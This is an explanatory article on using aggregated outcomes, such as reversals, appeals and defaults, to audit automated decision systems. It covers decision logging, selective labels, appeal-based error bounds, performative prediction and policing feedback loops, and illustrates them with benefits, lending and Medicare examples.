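# Outcome feedback for reviewing large volumes of automated decisions

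## What outcome feedback is and what it can show

Outcome feedback means systematically reporting outcomes to the people who review a decision system. An outcome is whatever someone later observes about a decided case, such as a borrower repaying a loan or an appeals officer overturning a refusal. Each outcome concerns one case, but outcome feedback is mostly about what becomes visible when someone adds up thousands of them and compares the result with the expected total.

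A decision system is the set of models, rules, data feeds and settings that together turn cases into decisions. It does not have to contain AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, counts both software that applies fixed rules and software that runs on a trained model as automated decision-making (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). Any model is only one part of the system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that deployed systems usually embed several models in a longer chain of data collection, infrastructure and human decisions, and that a failure can start in any of these or in the way they fit together.

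The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give a reason for every post they remove or account they restrict, and to file that reason in a central database. The database holds more than 3.6 billion reasons from 266 platforms, according to heise online's *50 million times right*. Spending one minute reading each would take 60 million hours, roughly a year's work for 35,000 people.

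### The limits of checking case by case

The usual response to worries about automated decisions is to have a person oversee the system. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents that take this approach. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input without defining it. Green compared the policies with research on how people work with algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies require, because they accept wrong advice and overrule good advice.

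Experiments have found both errors. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, had 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants. One group got advice from a model that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, a second got advice from a fair model without those inputs, and a third got no advice. The researchers told the first group that relying on their model might lead them to discriminate, but they followed its advice as often as the second group followed the fair model's.

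*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a deception-detection study, reports the opposite failure. One group of participants received advice from a model with an accuracy of 0.90 and could depart from its predictions. Their final accuracy was 0.76, so they would have done better to accept every prediction.

Reviewers may also not notice that their checking has failed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained silent defects. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed such a defect. Their confidence stayed flat from task to task, even though the share of defects they caught varied widely.

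How far this applies to a real office is less certain. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that the empirical work on oversight consists largely of controlled studies with artificial tasks, and that research on what people do in real settings is only beginning. Green also cites a more encouraging evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The evidence therefore suggests that case review can't be relied on to catch the system's mistakes, but it doesn't show that case review is useless.

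Green's remedy is to require agencies to justify an algorithm publicly, with evidence, before they adopt it. Outcome feedback starts once the system is running, and it addresses a problem that would remain even if every reviewer were excellent.

### A benefits agency and its reversals

In this invented example, a benefits agency's software ranks 100,000 claims every month by how likely they are to be wrong, and the agency stops payment on the top 5,000. Staff later review every stop. In a normal month they reverse 500, a reversal rate (the share of reviewed decisions that staff overturn) of 10%. This month they reverse 700, or 14%.

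Suppose 250 reviewers each review 20 stops a month. The average reviewer reverses two stops in a normal month and 2.8 in this one. Someone who reverses three instead of two has no reason to find that unusual. Even if all 700 reversals were correct, nobody would notice the increase until somebody counted reversals across all the reviewers.

The 14% is an aggregate result, meaning a count, rate or average over many decisions. The 10% is its baseline, the aggregate result that the agency would expect if nothing important had changed. With outcome feedback in place, the agency would proceed roughly as follows:

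1. Record each decision. The agency stores a decision record with the inputs, the versions in force, the rules that fired, the action and the time.
2. Link the outcome to the record. A reviewer may uphold or reverse a stop weeks afterwards, and the result has to find its way back to the right claim.
3. Compare the total with the baseline. If the gap exceeds an amount that the agency has set, an alert goes out.
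4. Locate the gap. Staff divide the caseload into slices, such as regions or types of claimant, and look for the ones with unusually many reversals.
5. Explain it. They list what could have produced the pattern: a new software version, a broken data feed, different guidance for the reviewers.
6. Test the explanations. One method is replay, which means running recorded claims through the system again with one part changed.
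7. Repair the cause, and put right the claims it affected.

The fourth and later steps are an inquiry, an organised search for the cause of an alert. Health regulators do something similar when a hospital has more deaths than expected.

### Why one outcome says little

Suppose the agency stops a payment because its data show the claimant's flight abroad in March but no return flight. She had come home by ferry, and she sends in payslips from a job in Leeds. The reviewer rightly reverses the stop, but it may still have been a reasonable decision given the information the system had at the time. A careless stop can also turn out to be right by luck.

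Decision analysts regard this distinction as elementary, but other people have trouble keeping to it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician performs a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had known the same things in both versions. Over all the matched pairs of cases, they rated the decision 0.70 higher when the outcome was good.

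This is outcome bias, which means letting the result affect the verdict on a decision when the result adds no information about how good the decision was. Twenty students is a very small sample, and each of them saw both endings. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The effect was larger, at 0.77 standard deviations or more, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. It held even among participants who said that outcomes should not count (0.64, with a wide margin of error), so knowing the principle apparently gives little protection.

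Someone reviewing a single reversed stop can follow Baron and Hershey's advice and go back over the decision from the decider's point of view at the time. This is easier with a decision system than with a physician, if the agency kept the record.

Baron and Hershey describe two legitimate uses of outcomes. An outcome can be a clue to what the decider knew, when the person judging the decision has no better source. People can also learn about probabilities from outcomes, as someone who draws cards from a deck of unknown composition learns a little about the share of red cards from each draw. This second use requires a series of similar decisions, which a system produces when it applies the same rules to thousands of claims.

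The arithmetic for the agency shows how much the series matters. Take two hypotheses, that the true reversal rate is still 10% and that it has become 14%. One reversed stop is 1.4 times as likely under the second as under the first, which is barely evidence at all. For the whole month, with 700 reversals and 4,300 stops upheld, the ratio is

$$\left(\frac{0.14}{0.10}\right)^{700} \times \left(\frac{0.86}{0.90}\right)^{4300} \approx 2 \times 10^{17}.$$

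This figure is too generous because it is based on the rate that happened to occur that month and on the assumption that the cases are independent, which they often aren't. Both problems matter when an agency decides how large a gap should trigger an alert, but they don't make a single case any more informative.

Outcome feedback doesn't show why decisions were made, however many outcomes are collected. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, the banking model that used gender and nationality judged 91.7% of applicants correctly, compared with 84.5% for the fair version. Anyone who went by outcomes alone would have picked the discriminatory model. Similarly, a reversal rate can stay steady while people's payments are stopped on grounds that no court would accept.

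### What the 14% shows

The 14% shows that something differs between this month and the usual one, but not what. The software may have changed, a data feed may have lost a field, or the claimants may be different people from last month's. The reviewers may also have become more lenient, in which case the figure has changed but the quality of the stops has not.

Reversals can also go up when every component works exactly as it did before. The agency stops the 5,000 highest-ranked claims, whatever their scores are. If fewer claims are wrong this month, the same quota reaches further down the ranking and stops more valid claims, so more stops are reversed. An official would need to check several things before asking who is responsible for the 14%, and it may be that no one is.

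The reversal rate is also not an error rate for the whole system, because nobody reviews the 95,000 claims that the agency went on paying. This is an instance of selective labels, where outcomes exist only for cases decided one way. The rate depends on who reviews the cases and which cases reach them. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed to them. Independent settlement bodies, which handled far fewer disputes, overturned 52% of the ones they closed in the first half of 2025. Neither figure is the share of all moderation decisions that were wrong, since users chose which decisions to contest.

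A real case of this kind occurred in 2025, when HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, used flight data to find people who still drew Child Benefit after leaving the country. After a pilot in 2024, it suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. HMRC says its staff made each decision to suspend, so this was not strictly automated decision-making, but a data match had picked out the cases. HMRC confirmed 54% of the matches it investigated as ineligible in the pilot and 38% in the rollout, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

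Several things had changed since the pilot, which made the lower figure hard to explain. HMRC had dropped an upfront check of payroll records, which in the pilot had cleared people with a UK job before HMRC stopped any payments. It had sent many claimants a much longer form and used flight data going back five years instead of one. Then, as complaints came in, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone and brought back a simpler payroll check, which it admits was less robust and tended to favour the claimant. HMRC first attributed the lower figure to the telephone route. The National Audit Office thought it likely that this route had lowered the standard of evidence. If so, part of the 16-point gap came from how HMRC established the outcomes and not from whom it had picked, but the size of that part can't be worked out from the two totals.

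Even the size of the gap depends on the denominator. HMRC reported 61% for the pilot because it left out people whom the payroll check had already cleared. Including them gives 54%. Both figures are based on the same 2,245 ineligible claimants, but comparing 61% with the rollout's 38% gives a fall of 23 points instead of 16.

The longer flight window also shows that a change can leave a total roughly unchanged. HMRC had not planned the longer window and found out about it only after the rollout had begun. About the same share of claimants matched the flight data as in the pilot, so HMRC had no reason to investigate based on that figure.

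## Recording decisions so that outcomes can be linked to them

HMRC's longer flight window left the total almost unchanged, but the longer window would have been obvious from a single decision record that included its length. Most of what an inquiry can find out months later depends on what the organisation stored on the day of the decision, because the case has since progressed and the software may be several versions newer.

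### One stopped claim, field by field

Take the benefits claimant who flew out in March and came home by ferry. Suppose the agency stopped her payment on 1 June, the day a new version of its model went live. Suppose also that its payroll feed had failed the night before, so the software never received the data about her job in Leeds. A usable record of the stop could look like this:

| Field | What the agency stored | What staff can find out from it later |
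|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | Claim 48213, decision 7 | Which review result belongs to this stop |
| Inputs as seen at the time | Flight out on 9 March, no return flight, payroll field empty | Whether the software had the wrong facts or made poor use of the right ones |
| Model version | 7.2, which gave a score of 0.83 | Whether staff reverse this version's stops more often than the previous version's |
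| Settings version | 41: stop the top 5,000 claims, search 12 months of flights | Whether someone changed a limit or a search window |
| Rules that fired | Rule 31: flight out, no return within 60 days | Which rules the reversed stops have in common |
| Action | Payment stopped, letter sent | What happened to the claimant |
| Time | 1 June, 02:14 | What else changed around then, and how old the case is now |

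The agency has to store a copy of the inputs with each decision. If it stores only a pointer to the claimant's file, a reviewer who opens the file in July will find payslips and a repaired payroll feed that weren't there at the time, and the decision to stop the benefit will look careless. A copy shows that the payroll field was empty. It also lets the reviewer tell whether the new model or the broken feed was responsible, which the date alone can't show because it is the same for both.

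Settings need their own version number because people often change them without releasing new software. The number should also cover data feed settings, such as how many years of flights the agency requests.

With a quota, the record should include the month's cut-off, which is the score of the 5,000th claim, as well as the claim's own score, because whether the agency stops a claim that scores 0.83 depends on the other 99,999 claims. If the cut-off was 0.85 in May and 0.79 in June, the agency would stop that claim in June but would have kept paying it in May. A falling cut-off under an unchanged model would also suggest that the agency had simply gone further down the ranking to fill its quota.

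The list of rules should include every rule that fired. Some systems stop checking after the first match, so nobody can tell from the record whether another rule would have stopped the claim anyway.

The action field is easy to get wrong where staff make the final decision, as they did at HMRC. The agency then needs to record both the software's recommendation and what the official did with it. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) calls it essential to record what actually happens, because daily practice tends to differ from the written procedure.

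### Matching outcomes to decisions

Claim 48213 had been through six decisions before this one. The identifier has two parts because a result that the reviewer files under the claim number alone may be attached to the wrong decision.

Some outcomes will still not match any recorded decision, and the agency should count them. Suppose staff record 700 reversals but can link only 630 to a stop. The 70 unlinked reversals are unlikely to be a random sample. They may come mostly from claimants who replied on paper, in which case any slice with many paper replies will appear to have fewer reversals than it does.

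The record of an outcome should include its date, who decided it and on what evidence. HMRC changed how it established eligibility halfway through its rollout. If each result is stored with the route used to establish eligibility, an analyst can at least compare claimants who took the same route, although people who telephone may differ from people who fill in a long form. A later outcome shouldn't overwrite an earlier one, since a tribunal may reverse a stop that the agency's own reviewer upheld.

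### Outcomes that arrive late

Suppose the agency makes all its stops on the first of the month and needs 90 days to finish reviewing them. Claimants with good evidence reply quickly, so reversals come early. The table compares 5,000 stops from a normal month with the June stops, which are on track for a 14% reversal rate.

| Days since the stop | Reviews finished | Reversed so far, normal group | Reversed so far, June group |
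|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,500 | 300 | 420 |
| 60 | 3,500 | 450 | 630 |
| 90 | 5,000 | 500 | 700 |

After 30 days, staff have reversed 420 of the 5,000 June stops, which is 28% of the stops they have reviewed and 8.4% of all stops. Neither percentage is comparable with the 10% baseline, which describes a group whose reviews are complete. The first would make June look much worse than usual, and the second better.

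The sound comparison is between groups of the same age. At 30 days, the June group has 420 reversals, 40% more than the 300 in a normal group. The final figures show the same increase, but the agency can see it two months before the last review. The method assumes that reviewers work at their usual pace and in their usual order. If the office hires more staff, reversals will come sooner without becoming more common, so the agency also needs to track the number of finished reviews at each age.

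Many organisations count outcomes by the month in which they arrive, which also obscures when a change happened. The reviews that the agency finishes in June concern stops from June, May and April. If the new model raised the reversals, the June total is 420 + 150 + 50 = 620, or 12.4% of the 5,000 reviews finished that month. The total rises to 680 in July and reaches 700, or 14%, only in August. An official who sees that 14% and looks only at what changed in August would miss a change made in June.

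Grouping the stops by date also helps to distinguish a change in the model from a change in the reviewers. A new model affects only the stops made after it went live. If the reviewers became more lenient in July, reversals would go up that month for all the groups under review, including the stops the old model made in May.

### Proxies

When an outcome takes too long to appear, an organisation can track a proxy, an earlier measure that usually rises and falls with the outcome. A lender may count borrowers who miss a payment in the first three months, because defaults can take years. The benefits agency could count claimants who telephone within a week of their benefits being stopped.

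Any proxy can change even when the outcome it stands for does not. If the agency prints its telephone number in larger type, more people will call, whether or not the stops have become worse. The agency can test the proxy on older groups, for which it has both the calls and the finished reviews, but a relationship that held last year may not hold once the agency changes its letter.

The reversal is itself a proxy, because the agency wants to know whether a stop was wrong but observes only whether a reviewer overturned it. If a claimant was entitled to the money but was in hospital and never replied, the agency will count the stop as correct.

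Cobbe and colleagues recommend recording which proxies the developers chose and why. Their example is a school's use of grade averages to measure student success. Someone who later reads only the totals may not realise that anyone made such a choice.

### What organisations record in practice

In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked practitioners what they record about their systems and how they use those records. They held seven focus groups with 37 people, mostly data scientists and engineers, from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Each session lasted 54 to 82 minutes. Participants mapped one of their own systems on a poster, then described how problems had surfaced in real incidents and how they had found the causes.

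In four of the seven sessions, teams tracked outcome measures such as conversion rates or prevented losses. Obstacles to tracking them also came up in four sessions. Feedback came too late, the product had no place to collect it, or regulation and business risk ruled out a holdout group, in which the organisation deliberately doesn't act on the system's decisions.

More teams (in six of the seven sessions) monitored the model's predictions, which are available immediately. One team expected its model to put about 5% of cases in the positive class and would treat a jump to 20% as a sign of a problem with either the population or the model. This check wouldn't help the benefits agency much, because its software stops 5,000 claims every month and the share of stops never changes.

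Participants said their organisations routinely kept version histories, but one at a financial technology company said that when a configuration changes, "no one goes ahead and automatically correlates it" with the shift that follows. People in the same session described "a pretty busy two weeks" of tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the loading of source data. The effects of that change had passed through several processing stages before anyone noticed. This was the only one of the seven sessions in which the researchers classed the monitoring as advanced.

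If each of that company's decision records had included the version of the loading settings, the team could have used a short database query to sort the false positives by version and see where they began to increase. This would have given them a date and a possible cause, but not proof, since other things may have changed on the same day.

Other teams' incidents also help show which fields to keep. One team found out after a few months that a filter had been excluding a quarter of its data. Another team had an automatically generated map of its processing steps and easily traced a drop in its sample to a single filter. Some faults in delivering data to the model showed up only in the inputs the model received, not in the stored tables, which is a good reason to copy the inputs when each decision is made.

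One participant at a bank guessed that the bank had "two orders of magnitude more rules" than models, or about a hundred rules per model. This single estimate suggests that an organisation that records only model versions will miss most of the parts that someone can change.

Leest and colleagues relied on participants' accounts of their practice and did not check them against dashboards or incident tickets. They recruited through LinkedIn, online communities and their own contacts, and none of the organisations was a public agency. The figure of four out of seven therefore does not show how common outcome tracking is in general. People who volunteer to discuss monitoring are probably more interested in it than most, so practice elsewhere could well be worse.

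### Records beyond the single decision

Some of what an inquiry needs won't be in any decision record. For example, a manager may have told reviewers in May to accept explanations by telephone, or the agency may have set the quota at 5,000 because its staff could review only that many stops. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for gaps that arise because the people in charge never realized such facts would matter.

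Their remedy is reviewability: keeping the records that insiders and outsiders need to assess both individual decisions and the whole process behind them. They take the idea from English administrative law. A court reviewing an official's decision generally asks whether the official reached it properly, not whether the decision was right. Officials must, for example, consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant. For claim 48213, a judge could ask whether the agency had considered payroll data, and could answer from the stored inputs without understanding the model. This kind of review is also less prone to outcome bias, since it doesn't start from how things turned out.

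Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages:

1. Commissioning, with records of what the system is for, what risks the organisation foresaw and what it bought from suppliers.
2. Model building, with records of where the data came from, how the developers prepared them, and how they trained and tested the model.
3. Decision-making, which covers deployment, use and consequences. The decision record belongs under use. Quality checks and anything else that follows from a decision belong under consequences.
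4. Investigation, with records of audits and of what the organisation disclosed to whom.

Cobbe and colleagues recommend keeping information that is accurate, proportionate, relevant to the people who may demand an account, and comprehensible to them. They don't recommend recording everything, because large stores of records are expensive and hard to search, and they can expose people's private lives. But an incomplete record can lead investigators to the wrong part of the process.

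To find out what distinguishes the stopped claims, the benefits agency's analysts need records of the 95,000 claims that it kept paying. Keeping full records of all of them is hard to justify, because they would contain the travel histories of people whose claims the agency had no reason to stop. The agency could keep full records for a random sample of these claims and only the score and versions for the rest, but its analysts would then know less about small groups.

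The reviewability proposal leaves much of the implementation to later research and does not measure whether organisations with such records find faults sooner. The incidents that Leest and colleagues collected suggest that they would, but a few anecdotes can't show how much time the records save or whether they are worth their cost.

### US guidance for banks

American bank regulators have long issued guidance on checking models against outcomes. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 version, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

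The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* retains outcomes analysis, which it defines as comparing a model's outputs with the corresponding real-world outcomes. If the two persistently differ by more than the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. The guidance also covers documentation and an inventory of models, but it doesn't recommend recording each decision.

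The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) is also not binding. It states that banks will face no supervisory criticism for departing from it, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor model management. Regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance's definition of a model excludes deterministic rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank could follow the guidance carefully, comparing its credit scores with actual defaults, and never examine the rules that turn those scores into refusals. This is a large omission if the participant's guess of a hundred rules per model is close to typical.

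Generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that produce content or carry out tasks on their own, are also out of scope. The regulators leave banks to decide on suitable controls for these systems. The OCC (2026) has since written a framework for examiners who assess banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions. Its components include performance monitoring and documentation. Newsroom America reported in November 2026 that the framework is a resource for examiners and sets no new expectations for banks.

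### The EU's logging and monitoring duties

The EU's AI Act requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI that public authorities use to decide on benefits and AI that lenders use to assess creditworthiness. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other legislation sets a different period.

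That is a low minimum for outcome feedback. Six months is enough for the benefits agency's reviews, but many borrowers who default do so years after the loan, and a lender that deletes its logs after six months will have no record of the decisions that led to those loans. Article 12 also sets out the purposes of the logs but lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, so a provider could plausibly comply with a log that omits the deployer's settings.

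Article 72 also requires providers to carry out post-market monitoring by systematically collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform in use. This is difficult because the deployer, rather than the provider, usually learns the outcomes. If the benefits agency had bought its software, the supplier would learn about reversals only if the agency reported them.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the part of the Act that contains the logging articles, partly because the technical standards were late. The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses, such as benefits and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards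 for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then.

The date for post-market monitoring is less clear. Article 72 is in a part of the Act that the EU did not postpone, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists it as applying since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in certain regulated products. But the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk are in the postponed part, so it is hard to see who could have this duty before those rules apply. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, according to the text of the amending law in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

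Systems already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A benefits agency in the EU that runs AI like that in the example could go without the required logs until then if it does not significantly change the system's design.

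## Outcomes that are missing or altered by the decision

Even a complete log of a lender's decisions has no repayment outcomes for the applicants it refused, because they never received a loan to repay or default on. Similarly, in bail decisions, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail until the trial, nobody learns whether he would have turned up on his own. The known outcomes come from the people whom the lender or judge considered safest, and these selective labels can make a decision system look better or worse than it is.

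### The outcome nobody sees

Statisticians describe the gap with potential outcomes. They write $Y(d)$ for what would happen in a case under decision $d$. For a loan applicant, $Y(1)$ is 1 if she would default after an approval and 0 if she would repay. The lender observes only $Y = Y(D)$, the outcome under the decision $D$ that it actually took. If $D=1$ means approval, the default rate that the lender would see if it approved everyone is

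$$P(Y(1)=1) = P(Y(1)=1 \mid D=1)\,P(D=1) + P(Y(1)=1 \mid D=0)\,P(D=0).$$

The lender's records contain everything on the right-hand side except $P(Y(1)=1 \mid D=0)$, the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.

Estimating how refused applicants would have behaved from approved applicants with similar records can give the wrong answer, because the decision may have depended on information missing from the records. Suppose 200 applicants have identical records, and a loan officer interviews them all. She approves the 100 who explain their finances convincingly, and 10 of them default. Of the 100 she refuses, 40 would have defaulted. An analyst who has only the records would estimate a default rate of 10% for all 200, but the rate would have been 25% if all had been approved. Having 20,000 applicants instead of 200 would make the analyst more confident in the estimate without correcting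 the error.

To remove the bias, an analyst has to adjust for everything that influenced the decision and is also related to the outcome, whether or not anyone recorded it (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025, *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*). That condition fails here because human deciders often have relevant information that is missing from the data. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a physician who looks at test results that the model never receives and a social worker who weighs what a caller told her.

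Full automation removes this problem, at least if the organisation stores every input, because software can't act on an impression from an interview. But it makes another problem worse, since a program that refuses everyone below a certain score leaves no approved applicants with low scores to compare with those it refused. Even reweighting the logged decisions can't help when applicants had no chance of approval.

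Human decisions can also leave some kinds of case without observed outcomes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, they propose treating the experts' prediction as the missing outcome in cases where experts almost always decide the same way.

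The researchers tried this on data from the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. The county knew whether a child was later placed outside the home only if a call worker had passed the referral on for investigation. For referrals with less than a 5% chance of being passed on, the researchers assumed that no placement would have followed. This hardly changed the model's performance on the real data, probably because few referrals were that predictable. They also built a partly artificial version of the data, in which they made the confident rejections correct. On that version, a model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on the rejected referrals, and this could not be seen from its results on the observed cases.

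The assumption is that experts who agree are right. If they share a prejudice, the method turns it into data.

### Appeals as a selective outcome

An appeal produces an outcome only for people who appeal. Suppose they contest a share $a$ of an organisation's decisions and win a share $r$ of those appeals. Count every successful appeal as an error and every failed one as a correct decision, and let $q$ be the unknown share of errors among the decisions that nobody contested. The overall error share is then $ar + (1-a)q$. Since $q$ can be anything from 0 to 1,

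$$ar \;\le\; \text{error share} \;\le\; ar + (1-a).$$

If people appeal 10% of decisions and win 80% of the appeals, the error share is between 8% and 98%. The width of this range is always the share of decisions not appealed, $1-a$, so a higher success rate raises both ends without narrowing it. The benefits agency doesn't have this problem with its stops because its staff review all of them.

Medicare Advantage, the part of the US Medicare programme that private insurers run, shows how wide the range is in practice. Insurers require doctors to get advance approval for many treatments, and some use AI to review the requests. In 2024 they fully or partly denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients and providers appealed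 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, covers a narrower group, requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility in June 2024. The table applies the formula to both sets of figures and to KFF's figures for one insurer, Kaiser.

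| Denials | Appealed | Overturned on appeal | Lowest possible error share | Highest possible error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Skilled nursing admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Kaiser, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% | 99.2% |

Kaiser overturned a much smaller share of appealed denials than the average insurer, but so few people appealed that this barely limits what share of all its denials could have been wrong.

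A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth illustrates the problem with reading $r$ as an error rate. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company denied care with an AI model that it knew had a "90% error rate". According to Healthcare Dive, the suit alleges that more than 90% of the model's denials were overturned after an appeal. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Those two numbers are consistent with an error share anywhere from 0.2% to 99.98%. Even KFF's much higher appeal share for Medicare Advantage, 11.5%, would leave the range almost as wide. The case was ongoing in September 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), and UnitedHealth has had to hand over internal information, which could reveal more about the model than the appeals do.

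Guessing who appeals is not a reliable way to narrow the range. People with strong cases have more reason to contest a denial, which would make the unappealed denials more likely to be correct than the appealed ones. But a patient who has just left hospital may be too ill to appeal, however strong her case is. The inspector general took the 95% as a reason to worry about the denials that nobody appealed.

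Even the lower limit depends on counting every reversal as an error. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document when it was denied. Insurers may also have a reason to reverse correct denials. When an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and KFF points out that losing there would hurt the plan's public quality rating. If a third of the denials reversed in 2024 had been correct, the lower limit would fall from 9.3% to 6.2%.

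KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed standard denials in 2025. These are the newest figures, but they can't be used for this calculation because insurers must publish the percentage but not the number of appeals.

### When the decision changes the outcome

When a hospital's warning system flags a patient, nurses treat the patient early. If the treatment works, the patient doesn't fall ill, and the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

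Take an invented hospital with 10,000 patients and a treatment that prevents two thirds of the illness among those it warns about.

| | Would fall ill without early treatment | Fell ill in fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients with a warning | 300 | 100 |
| 9,000 patients without one | 100 | 100 |
| Share of ill patients who had a warning | 75% | 50% |

The system found three quarters of the patients who would have fallen ill without treatment, but judged by outcomes, it will appear to have found only half. Only 10% of its warnings will appear justified, instead of 30%. If the hospital improves the treatment so that just 30 of the warned patients fall ill, these apparent figures drop to 23% and 3%. Better care would then trigger an alert set on either figure.

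In potential-outcomes notation, the warning system predicts $Y(0)$, illness without early treatment, but the hospital sees $Y(1)$, the outcome with early treatment, for everyone the nurses treat. The effect of treatment on a patient is $Y(1)-Y(0)$, which nobody can observe directly because each patient is either treated early or not. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations should judge decision systems by such effects, averaged over many people, and not by predictive accuracy alone. The paper accepts that prediction is enough when people already know what a decision does. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because they already know that umbrellas keep off the rain.

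Effective decisions also make old data misleading. If a court begins to help released defendants get to their hearings, a model trained on earlier defendants will overstate the risk of releasing the current ones. Raji and colleagues use the term "zombie predictions" for this.

A decision can affect some outcomes but not others. Stopping the benefits claimant's payment in June can't change whether she was living in the country in May, but it could affect whether she fell behind on her rent in July.

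### Decisions that produce their own evidence

A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose a lender predicts that 20% of a group of borrowers will default and charges them a high interest rate to cover the losses. The payments are so large that 20% do default, whereas only 8% would have at an ordinary rate. The default rate matches the forecast every quarter, so no alert goes out.

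Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call predictions that influence what they predict performative. In *Performative Prediction*, they write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears once an organisation deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. A model $\theta_S$ is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces would leave it unchanged:

$$\theta_S \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_S)}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)],$$

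where $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of prediction error. They proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the data respond only mildly to changes in the model and the loss function is sufficiently smooth and curved. A different model might still have a lower loss on the data that it would itself produce. And low loss is no guarantee that people are better off: the lender's forecast of 20% is accurate, but its borrowers would prefer the world in which 8% default.

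*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) studies a loop in which decisions determine where police look for offences. Its model is an urn containing balls of two colours, one colour for each district. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn from the urn determines which district the police patrol. The ball then goes back into the urn, along with another of the same colour if the patrol discovers an offence.

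Suppose the two districts have equally many offences, but old records give district A 60 balls and district B 40. The patrol visits A more often, so it finds more offences there and adds more balls for A. On average, A's share of the balls stays at 60%. In any single run, the share drifts and settles at a value that depends on chance and the starting records, not on the crime rates. A small difference in the actual crime rates has an extreme effect. If the patrol finds an offence on 11% of its visits to A and 10% of its visits to B, A eventually gets practically all the patrols, although a split in proportion to the two rates would give it 52%.

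The mistake is to count discovered offences without allowing for how often police visit each district. Ensign and colleagues correct it by adding a ball to the urn less often when the discovery comes from a heavily patrolled district. They also found that including offences reported by residents, which don't depend on where police patrol, weakens the feedback loop but doesn't remove it.

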